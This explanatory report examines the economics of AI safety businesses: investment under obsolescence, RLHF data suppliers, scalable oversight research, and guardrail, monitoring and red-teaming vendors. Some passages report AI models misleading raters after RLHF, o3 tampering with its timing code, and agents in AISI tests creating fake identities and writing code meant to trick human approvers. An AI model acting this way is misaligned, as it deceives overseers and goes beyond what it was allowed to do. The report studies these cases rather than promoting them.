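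Pindyck (1990) gives a standard example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300. A firm that waits a year gives up the first $100 sale but can choose not to build if the price falls. Waiting has an expected net value of $386 in today's money, so the right to decide later is worth $86.

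In Pindyck's example, the widget price could stand for whether a safety tool will still have customers after the next generation of models. But sometimes a firm should invest without waiting to find out. Pindyck's firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because the sale it would lose by waiting is then worth more than knowing the price. A firm may also have to move early if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

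*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot earns nothing directly, but the company learns things from it that make a later deployment more valuable. Running the pilot is better than waiting only if that knowledge is worth more than the pilot costs.

In the model, faster progress can also justify delay. Leaving aside what a company learns from using the system, this happens when the probability that adopting later will be worthwhile is higher than the share of future progress that a system installed today could incorporate. For example, if adopting later has an 80% chance of being worthwhile and today's system could incorporate only 30% of future progress, faster progress favours waiting. A system with easily replaceable parts can incorporate more of that progress, which strengthens the case for deploying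 now.

Firms selling safety tools face a difficulty because customers can put off buying a tool that may soon be obsolete. Tewari's model leaves out competition and values deployment only by the company's profit from it. A company that waits to install a safety tool also leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and it may not suffer the resulting harm itself.

### Shifts that hit many products, or create demand

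A funder might try to reduce the risk by backing ten tools instead of one. At h = 0.5, each tool has about a 39% chance of being stranded within a year. If those risks were independent, the chance of all ten being stranded within a year would be less than 1 in 10,000. If one shift would strand them all, the chance would be about 39%, although the average loss would be the same in both cases. People who rely on several protections face a similar problem if those protections fail together.

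Investors have already treated one release as a threat to a whole industry. In February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, an AI tool that checks software for security flaws. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that shares in JFrog, which helps companies secure the software they build, fell nearly 25% on launch day. On the next full trading day CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell about 11%, although the three sell quite different products.

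For CrowdStrike, that reaction soon looked badly wrong. CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter ending in October was 28% higher than a year earlier, and it added a record $419 million of annual recurring revenue, 58% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). George Kurtz, its chief executive, said that a product for securing AI agents had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year, 24/7 Wall St. reported. CrowdStrike's shares were up 133% for the year by December 4, according to *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

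More capable AI can replace existing protection, but it can also create new things to protect. The formula leaves this out because it counts every shift as a threat. If half of the shifts in the one-a-year case leave the tool's earnings untouched, the effective obsolescence rate is 0.5 a year, and the tool breaks even without any adaptation. If some of that half raise its earnings instead, it makes a profit. CrowdStrike is a large company with many products, so its growth doesn't show that a small firm with a single tool would have benefited.

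### Profit and public safety

The formula measures a tool's value to its owner, which can be very different from its value to the public. Suppose the example tool benefits society by $20 million a year, of which the owner keeps $6 million as margin. At h = 1, without adaptation, the owner loses $4.5 million by building it, so a profit-seeking firm would turn the project down even though society as a whole would gain about $8.2 million.

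Innovators generally keep very little of the value they create. Nordhaus put their share at about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in US business between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER. The share varies widely by industry and is larger where patents are strong, as in medicines. Safety products face an added difficulty because many of the people they protect aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, so AI companies have less reason to pay to prevent it.

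Two theoretical papers find similar gaps within AI. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies spend too little on making AI tests valid because the test maker collects only part of the value that valid tests give everyone who relies on the results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because those firms and their users receive some of the benefit. But competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on who is paying and how much competition they face.

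Profit can also overstate a tool's public value. For example, a new filter that wins customers from an equally good one earns money without making anyone safer.

The private and public values can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model maker adds a free filter that is weaker than a paid one, just as open-weight models make attacks cheaper. Customers cancel the paid filter and its value to the owner falls to almost nothing, although it would prevent more harm each year than before if they kept using it. A foundation or government would need to estimate the harm prevented separately from the sales, using a different rate for how soon the protection will fail. It could then find good reasons to keep paying for a tool that customers no longer buy.

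## Human feedback and the firms that supply it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Labs use it to make models more helpful and less harmful, and several firms grew large by supplying the raters. Rating gets harder as models improve, because people have to judge answers they couldn't have written themselves. Labs have since changed both the method and the people they pay. In July 2026, shares in Appen, once a leading supplier, were about 98% below their peak.

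### How RLHF works

Developers start with a model that already writes fluently. They give it a prompt, such as a question about a tax form, and have it write two or more answers. A rater chooses the best one, and raters repeat this for many thousands of prompts.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

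P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Finally, developers train the main model against the reward model. The main model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the main model tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. People don't need to read the answers at this stage, so a limited number of human choices, and any errors in them, can shape a very large amount of training.

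Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early result in 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used feedback from about 40 contractors to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method later that year.

### Where raters fail

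RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad, though they needn't be right every time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and the method still worked. Raters' mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they are random, but not if they all go in the same direction.

Suppose a rater has half an hour to compare two 3,000-line changes to a large program. One is correct. The other is tidier and better explained, but in rare conditions it lets one customer read another's records, a flaw that would take an expert a day to find. If 70% of raters choose the tidier change, the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 points higher. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the estimate of that mistaken preference more precise. The same problem arises with a long mathematical proof that has a false step on page 30,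 because a rater who can't follow the argument has to judge it by how convincing it looks.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF the model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The model was much weaker than today's best, and the time limit made judging harder, but a time limit is realistic. By early 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours, and no lab can pay for a 12-hour check of every answer.

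RLHF has stopped working for some tasks but is still useful for others. Most people can still tell whether an answer is rude or ignores the question. But ratings of difficult tasks come in the same format and cost the same as ratings of easy ones, so a developer can keep buying them without noticing that they no longer provide much information.

### AI feedback

Labs can get around the limits of human raters by having a model compare answers instead. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022, called Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers to follow them. A model then chose which of two answers followed the principles better, and these choices replaced human ones in training the reward model for harmlessness.

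Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). On a summarising task, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference too small to matter. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of answers from the model trained on AI feedback were harmless, against 76% for the one trained on human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

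This was bad news for anyone selling simple ratings. It is weaker evidence about hard tasks, because Google's researchers relied on people to check the AI feedback, and people can judge a summary fairly well. AI feedback depends on the judging model recognising good work and not sharing the faults of the model it judges. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to favour their own text, so the second condition can fail even when the first holds.

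A model can also help a human rater instead of replacing one. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, though it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Such help is valuable, but even Anthropic's newer code reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind the company's past incidents.

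### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. In the code change example, one debater could point to the single line that fails to check a customer's permissions, and the other would have to defend it. The judge would then need half an hour to check that line instead of a day to check all 3,000.

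The main result comes from Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which the debaters had read a story and the judges hadn't. With debate, human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it. These judges lacked information, but a person judging a proof has all the information and lacks the skill to use it, which may be harder to fix.

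Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose, and on the debaters being able to narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. A dishonest debater might build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to prevent this and proved that an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent. The proof applies only if tiny changes in how likely each step is to be true don't affect the argument's conclusion, and many real arguments may not meet that condition.

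In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play several games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other, and rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one used in chess. They estimated that oversight of a model 400 points stronger would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and 10% of the time when the stronger model had planted a security hole in code, even with a well-chosen chain of intermediate overseers. Debate had the highest success rate of the games tested, but a method that fails about half the time would need other protections around it.

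### Weak-to-strong training

The final proposal is to accept that the supervisor is worse than the model and find out how much a poor supervisor can still help. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human. They trained a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap it recovered between the small model's score and its own score when trained on correct answers. For example, if those scores are 60% and 90%, a large model that scores 84% after training on the small model's answers has recovered 80% of the gap.

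GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, recovered close to 80% of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. This result used an added training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, even when they differed from the labels. The simple version of the method, without that term, recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which answers people prefer, which is the reward model's job in RLHF.

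It can work because the large model has already learned a lot about the task, so imperfect labels may be enough to show it what the supervisor wants. This assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge, that it won't learn to copy a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, and that it isn't hiding what it can do. The experiments can't test the last assumption well, because the models in them had no evident reason to hide anything.

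The Claude agents that later recovered 97% of the gap had their work scored against known answers, which a lab supervising work beyond human ability would lack. AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong training all still need a judge whose errors aren't systematic, so they may fail together. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine this possibility for a wider range of techniques.

### Appen: a crowd of general raters

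This change was a commercial problem for the firms that supplied human judgement. Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996, has more than a million contractors who label images, transcribe speech and judge whether search results are relevant. Its shares reached A$42 during the pandemic technology boom, which valued the company at A$5 billion.

In January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by March 19. The contract had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, 30% of Appen's $273 million revenue. Appen said it had no prior knowledge of the decision. Its shares fell by as much as 41% in a day, to A$0.27, Business News Australia reported.

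The table gives Appen's revenue in millions of US dollars. The 2024 figures come from Mathers's *Appen trims full-year loss as AI projects boost revenue*, and the 2025 figures come from Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026).

| Year | Total revenue | Revenue without the Google contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 388.5 | not published |
| 2023 | 273.0 | 190.2 |
| 2024 | 234.3 | 220.9 |
| 2025 | 230.8 | 230.8 |

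Appen's total revenue fell by 1.5% in 2025. The company announced growth of 4.5%, which is correct only if the 2024 figure excludes Google's last payments.

All of Appen's growth now comes from its Chinese division. In the first half of 2026 the company's revenue rose 17% to $119.9 million, according to Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026). The Chinese division grew 80% to $76.2 million, mostly from work on generative AI for Chinese model makers. The rest of the company shrank 27% to $43.7 million and lost money, because its "traditional work" was declining faster than new projects could replace it. If Appen meets its revenue forecast of $270 million to $300 million for the year, it will be about the size it was in 2023, but with very different customers. Investors have been doubtful, and the shares fell from A$1.325 when Appen published its annual results in February to A$0.888 by July, according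 to InvestSMART's *Appen Limited (ASX:APX)* (2026).

### Scale AI: from street scenes to language models

Scale AI has already survived one change in the kind of data AI developers need. It started in 2016 by supplying people to label images for self-driving cars. It later moved into satellite images and online shopping, and then into rating and writing text for language models. Verdict reported that its 2024 revenue was $870 million, including about $150 million from Google.

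In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. Scale's other big customers competed with Meta, and Scale saw their unreleased work. *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, said that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and was already talking to Scale's rivals. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale. About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff.

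Scale AI's revenue didn't collapse after its deal with Meta. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) put it at just under $1 billion for 2025. Scale's own *Scale's next era* (2026) described the data business as profitable and growing strongly, and at its best in the second half of the year, after the deal. Scale doesn't report Meta's purchases separately, so outsiders can't tell how well it replaced the customers it lost.

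Scale's managers have nevertheless invested in a different business, building AI applications for companies and governments. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported in July that Scale expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies data to frontier labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models that team helps improve, so the 2025 break may have been less complete than it seemed at the time.

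Scale's owners did very well. Meta paid more than five times as much for its stake as Scale had ever earned in revenue. If the data business is stranded, Meta will bear much of the loss, though it may think hiring Wang was worth the price.

### Experts and scored environments

Labs still buy a great deal of human judgement, but now from specialists rather than general raters. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, describes labs looking for thousands of specialists to assess answers, write preference data and build training environments, and argues that platforms like Appen offer volume without the expertise. For example, a doctor can spot a dangerous dose that a general rater would miss.

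A training environment is a simulated workplace with automatic scoring. For example, an accountant might help build a copy of a bookkeeping program, fill it with a month of invoices and hide three errors in them. An AI agent tries to correct the accounts, and a script compares the final balance with the right one. The lab runs the task many times and trains the model to work more like it did in the attempts that scored well. The accountant defines success once instead of reading every attempt.

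In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, using automatic rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting, with no human ratings of its reasoning. Its accuracy on a well-known school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This kind of scoring doesn't reward a wrong answer for being persuasive, so it removes the weakness that Wen and colleagues had found in human raters.

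The method assumes instead that the score measures what the developer wants. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its program. Many jobs have no exact answer to check, so experts write a list of criteria and a model applies them. This requires the same assumptions as AI feedback.

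Training environments lose their value quickly. If a model succeeds at every attempt at a task, training has no worse attempts to compare with better ones, and the model learns nothing more from that task. A single model release can therefore strand a supplier's stock of tasks, but it also creates demand for harder ones. The supplier's ability to find experts and write harder tasks keeps its value for longer.

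So far demand has grown much faster than old tasks have become obsolete. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which recruits experts for the labs, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reported that by June Mercor's sales were running at $2 billion a year, up from $1 billion four months earlier, and that it was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion. Sacra points out that gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its experts, so it overstates what the company keeps.

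### How much of each fall was a capability shift

The dates of Appen's decline don't fit well with the idea that better models ruined the company. Its shares fell 41% to A$0.27 after Google's announcement, so they were trading at about A$0.46 just before it, already almost 99% below their peak. Mathers reports in *Appen shares crash after Google terminates contract* that the shares had fallen 80% over the preceding twelve months. They must therefore have lost roughly 95% of their peak value by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

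Revenue figures allow a rougher split. Between 2022 and 2025, Appen lost $115.5 million in annual revenue before Google left and another $82.8 million when it did, and regained about $41 million. Dependence on one customer therefore explains at most 42% of the gross revenue loss. Appen blamed the earlier losses on a slowdown in the technology market and on customers rethinking their AI strategies. It's hard to say how much of that rethinking was due to better models, and Google gave no reason for leaving beyond a strategic review.

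The clearest sign of a capability shift came later, when Appen's revenue outside China, excluding Google, fell 21% in 2025 and another 27% in the first half of 2026. Mercor's sales grew rapidly in the same months, so the market for human data wasn't shrinking, but labs wanted work that Appen's crowd was badly suited to. Even here, one customer affects the results. Appen's revenue outside China grew 20% from the first quarter to the second, but 65% excluding its largest client.

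Scale's customers make it easier to tell the causes apart:

- Google had planned to increase its spending by a third, from $150 million to $200 million, and changed course within days of the Meta deal. That looks like a conflict of interest and very little else.
- OpenAI had reportedly decided to pull back several months before the deal, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*, so the conflict can't have been its original reason. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* dates the withdrawal to after the deal, but it also notes that labs had begun to want small groups of verified experts instead of large general crowds.
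- Meta had no conflict of interest at all, yet some of its researchers considered Scale's data to be of low quality and preferred to use Mercor and a rival called Surge, as Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* reported.

Poor quality and capability shifts overlap as causes. Data that was good enough to train a weak model may be useless for a strong one, even though the supplier's work hasn't changed. Better models also make it more tempting for raters to have a model do their work, which leaves the customer paying human prices for AI feedback. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it.

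Labs can also bring the work in-house. In June, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had angered elite engineers by drafting them to label data. Few companies would choose such expensive labellers if cheaper ones could do the job, so the work may now require a lot of skill.

Mercor doesn't share the weakness of Appen's crowd, but like Appen it depends on a few buyers. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. A security breach in the spring, unrelated to AI progress, may have exposed customer data, but Mercor's sales kept growing.

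A supplier's obsolescence rate is the sum of the rates of its separate risks. If the rate is 0.3 a year for capability shifts and 0.2 for the loss of its main customer, the total is 0.5, and the supplier's expected life is two years, compared with 3.3 if capability shifts were the only risk. Signing up more labs would reduce the risk from losing the main customer but do little about capability shifts, because the labs use similar methods and could all stop needing the same experts at about the same time.

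## Filters, monitoring and red-teaming sold to companies that use AI

Appen, Scale and Mercor sell to companies that train models. Another group of firms sells safety to companies that use them, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or an insurer with an agent that handles claims. These customers usually can't retrain the model, so they buy protection to put around it. Guardrails block bad inputs and outputs, and monitoring records what AI agents do. In red-teaming, people or software try to make a system misbehave so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. (Tests of dangerous capability are a separate business, mostly for labs and governments.)

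### Guardrails

A guardrail usually sits between the customer's application and the model. When someone types a question into a bank's chatbot, for example, a classifier checks it first. The classifier is often a small model trained on many examples of attacks and ordinary requests. It scores how likely the message is to be an attack, and the software blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Similar checks run on the chatbot's answer, for instance to catch other customers' account numbers. *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*, in CX Today, describes the startup's product as a firewall that evaluates everything going into and out of a model. The bank's security department typically pays, through a subscription or a fee for each check.

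Setting the threshold is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose the bank receives a million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages will stop 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages, so more than 99% of its blocks are mistakes. The bank can raise the threshold to block fewer customers by mistake, but then more attacks get through.

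In a chat, a mistaken block does little harm because the customer can rephrase the question. An agent that reads 50 emails and web pages to complete one task has to pass 50 checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will interrupt about 39% of harmless tasks, and even a 0.1% chance will interrupt about 5%.

Agents can also do harm without any suspicious text. "Delete the old records" is a sensible instruction for one database and a disastrous one for another, and a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two cases. Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), a Chinese business report on the companies trying to control AI, describes the same change in customers' concerns, from early chatbots that could say the wrong thing to agents that can also read, alter and delete things they shouldn't.

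Guardrails are designed for chat, or at least for short exchanges in which the text itself shows the danger. They also depend on new attacks resembling those in the classifier's training data, and determined attackers have got past commercial filters. The biggest danger for customers is that a filter will stop working without their noticing. The vendor may lose its revenue before then if a larger company absorbs its business. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon already offer their own filters, which Sacra lists among the systems that Promptfoo's testing software can connect to.

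### Monitoring

Monitoring software connects to a company's systems and records which agent acted, what data it opened, which tools it used and what it changed. Suppose the insurer's claims agent opened 40 files, sent 38 letters and tried to read the payroll. A simple rule can flag the payroll attempt, because the agent doesn't need that data for its work. Checking whether the 38 letters were correct takes someone who understands the claims, and a company that uses agents to save labour will be tempted to give that job to another model.

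Records of an agent's actions will probably stay useful for longer than judgements of them. Recording requires only that the agent act through systems the company can observe, and the records become more useful as agents do more. Judging also requires a checker that can follow the agent's work, and estimates by Engels and colleagues for oversight of much stronger models suggest that checkers may lose that ability.

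Some agents already try to deceive the people who check their work. In controlled tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Huxiu, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's agents took 17 of those actions. The actions included creating fake online identities and writing malicious code meant to trick a person into approving it. A good log would contain every one of these actions, but it would help the company only if someone reading it recognised them in time.

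The part of a monitoring product that judges agents' actions is therefore the most likely to stop working. Agent platforms are most likely to absorb the part that records those actions, because whoever runs the agents can log them most easily. OpenAI (2026) plans to build reporting and traceability into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run agents. An outside vendor could still sell to companies whose agents run on several platforms.

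Customers can also limit the damage an agent can do, which makes it less important to catch every bad action. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its 2026 list for AI agents in December 2025. In it, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. OWASP had already named excessive agency as a risk in its 2025 list for language-model applications, where it also doubted that anyone had a foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. But the newer guidance puts much more emphasis on limiting what a compromised agent can do.

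For example, a shop could set its payment system to cap its refund agent's payouts at $5,000 a day. An attacker who took complete control of the agent could then steal no more than $5,000 a day in refunds, however clever the attack or the model. This protection doesn't depend on how intelligent the checker is. But customers want agents to do more, which creates commercial pressure to raise the cap, and each increase lets an attacker steal more.

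### Red-teaming

Companies buy red-teaming before they launch an AI application, and again when they change it. They can hire specialists for a few weeks or use software that writes attacks, sends them to the application and uses a model or a set of rules to decide which ones succeeded. The software then gives developers a list of weaknesses, usually sorted by severity. F5, which sells software for delivering and securing applications, says that CalypsoAI's product tests systems against more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and turns the results into a risk score.

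Promptfoo's software also uses the weaknesses it finds to write or update a guardrail's blocking rules, according to Sacra, and it applies those rules to an agent's tool use as well as to text. This makes the guardrail easier to adapt after a capability shift.

Red-teaming relies on known patterns of attack. If 2% of the attempts in a test succeed, the customer learns how the system handles attempts of that sort, but very little about kinds of attack nobody thought to include. The result also goes out of date when the customer switches to a new model or gives the application another tool. This hurts anyone still relying on the old report, but it lets the vendor sell another test. Suppliers of training environments get repeat business in much the same way.

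The main threat to these products is that AI models and the companies that sell them could take over the work. A model that is good at security work can write the attacks used in red-teaming, and the company that sells the model can run the tests as part of its platform. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that Modal uses AI models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Those consultants look for flaws in computer systems generally, but consultants who test AI applications face much the same competition.

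Cheaper testing can also lead companies to test more. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the assistant startup Town, said in the same article that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive but is now worthwhile. Specialists who charge by the day may lose work even as their customers test far more.

### What the buyers bought

Five of the better-known firms have agreed to be acquired since 2024. The table shows Lakera's price net of the cash it held.

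| Firm | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 24, 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 22, 2025 | $634.5 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced September 11, 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the fourth quarter of 2025 | About $190 million |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 9, 2026 | Undisclosed |

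Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) gives the completion date for the Robust Intelligence acquisition, and Check Point's annual results give the price for Lakera. The three known prices total about $1 billion.

Owners seem to have done well where the price is public. CalypsoAI had raised just over $40 million since 2018, and F5 paid more than four times that. The investors' return was a lower multiple, because founders and employees normally own part of a startup. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* lists $44 million in funding rounds between 2019 and 2021, but the purchase price isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether those investors made money.

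A good price doesn't mean the product will last. Palo Alto Networks (2025) had to divide the price of Protect AI among the things it had bought, and its annual report gives an unusually detailed view of the result:

- It valued the technology at $70 million, or 11% of the price. In its three other startup purchases since late 2022 for which it gives a breakdown, the share was between 14% and 29%.
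- It put $515.8 million down as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a separate asset. It attributed this mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the benefits of combining the technology with its own platforms.
- It gave employees replacement share awards worth $106.5 million, of which $79.4 million is for work they have yet to do. Keeping the staff will therefore cost more than the technology was worth.
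- It listed no separate value for Protect AI's customer relationships. When it bought part of IBM's security business in 2024, it valued those relationships at $464 million.

Goodwill is a residual, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They suggest that Palo Alto Networks was paying mostly for people who could build the next product and for a chance to sell that product to its own customers. It expects the technology to last five years, which corresponds to an obsolescence rate of about 0.2 a year. Five years looks optimistic for AI security, but it may be the company's habit, since it used the same figure for the other three startups.

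Check Point had to keep buying companies after it acquired the AI security startup Lakera. It had looked at more than 20 such startups before choosing Lakera, which had about 70 employees, a filter called Lakera Guard, a testing product called Lakera Red and a collection of over 80 million attack data points, Calcalist reported. In early 2026 Check Point bought three more firms. One of them added dedicated controls for autonomous agents to Check Point's AI security platform, according to The Jerusalem Post. SecurityWeek cites a report that the three cost about $150 million together, including $85 million for a firm in another line of security.

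The agent controls therefore cost at most about $65 million, a third of the price paid for Lakera. This is one real figure for k, the cost of adapting a product in the earlier formula, although Lakera already served customers with agents and its filter hadn't necessarily failed. A startup on its own would have struggled to spend that much within months of its last big investment, so being part of a larger company can help a product survive a shift.

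Whether an acquired safety tool stays independent of AI labs depends on who buys it. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5 and Check Point make their money from networks and security, so a customer who uses their tools to check an OpenAI model still gets an outside check. But Promptfoo will belong to OpenAI, and many of its users rely on it to look for faults in OpenAI's models or to compare those models with a rival's. More than 130,000 people use Promptfoo each month, across models from several providers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*.

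OpenAI has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version, which gives users some protection because anyone can inspect the code or continue developing it separately. The promise doesn't cover which new tests the staff will write first, or how quickly they will support a competitor's latest model. Scale AI's customers had a similar worry after its deal with Meta, and some of the largest cut back their work with the company. Promptfoo's customers may react less strongly, because Promptfoo handles less sensitive material when they run it on their own computers.

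### New money and the market forecast

Investors are still funding safety firms, though not every kind. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts $369 million of funding in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The publisher sells reports on this market, so it has an incentive to make the market look active. Its 2026 total also includes $150 million for LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers and arguably measures quality rather than safety. Without LMArena, the total is $289 million.

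Firms that sell only guardrails raised $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in those five months of 2026. New Market Pitch thinks guardrails are becoming a feature of larger products. The acquisitions fit that view, but there were only three funding deals for these firms in 2025, and at that rate five months without one would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

Investors are funding firms that monitor AI agents. Huxiu reports that Obsidian Security raised $85 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion, partly to monitor agents inside business software. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in early September and is putting much of its effort into protecting agents while they run. Its chief executive, Chris Sestito, said annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars, with over 90% of the growth from new customers.

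This is encouraging, because new customers were the signal that Chegg's managers should have watched. It also means that at least 81% of HiddenLayer's recurring revenue comes from customers who signed up within the past year, many of whom have probably not yet had to decide whether to renew. The company has shown that people want to buy its product during this capability regime, but we won't know for another year or two whether they will keep it through the next.

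The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on securing AI will grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects organisations to spend $247.5 billion on information security as a whole, so the 2026 figure is about 1% of that total. The table shows Gartner's breakdown in millions of dollars.

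| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

Most guardrails and red-teaming tools belong under application security. Usage control covers what employees do with AI tools, and a gateway is a single point through which a company sends all its requests to models. Nearly half the market falls under "Other", so the forecast is less informative about any particular product than a reader would expect from the headline.

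If the market grows this fast, a vendor whose market share halves in 2027 and again in 2028 would still earn about 68% of its 2026 revenue in 2028. But Gartner also expects more competition. It expects big vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, and security companies to buy many of the startups in the other two named segments.

### The labs as competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved into security in 2026. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the more direct threat to the firms described here, because it will make automated testing a "native part" of Frontier. The tests will look for prompt injections, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that break company policy, which is nearly everything a red-teaming startup sells. OpenAI says over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already use Promptfoo's tools.

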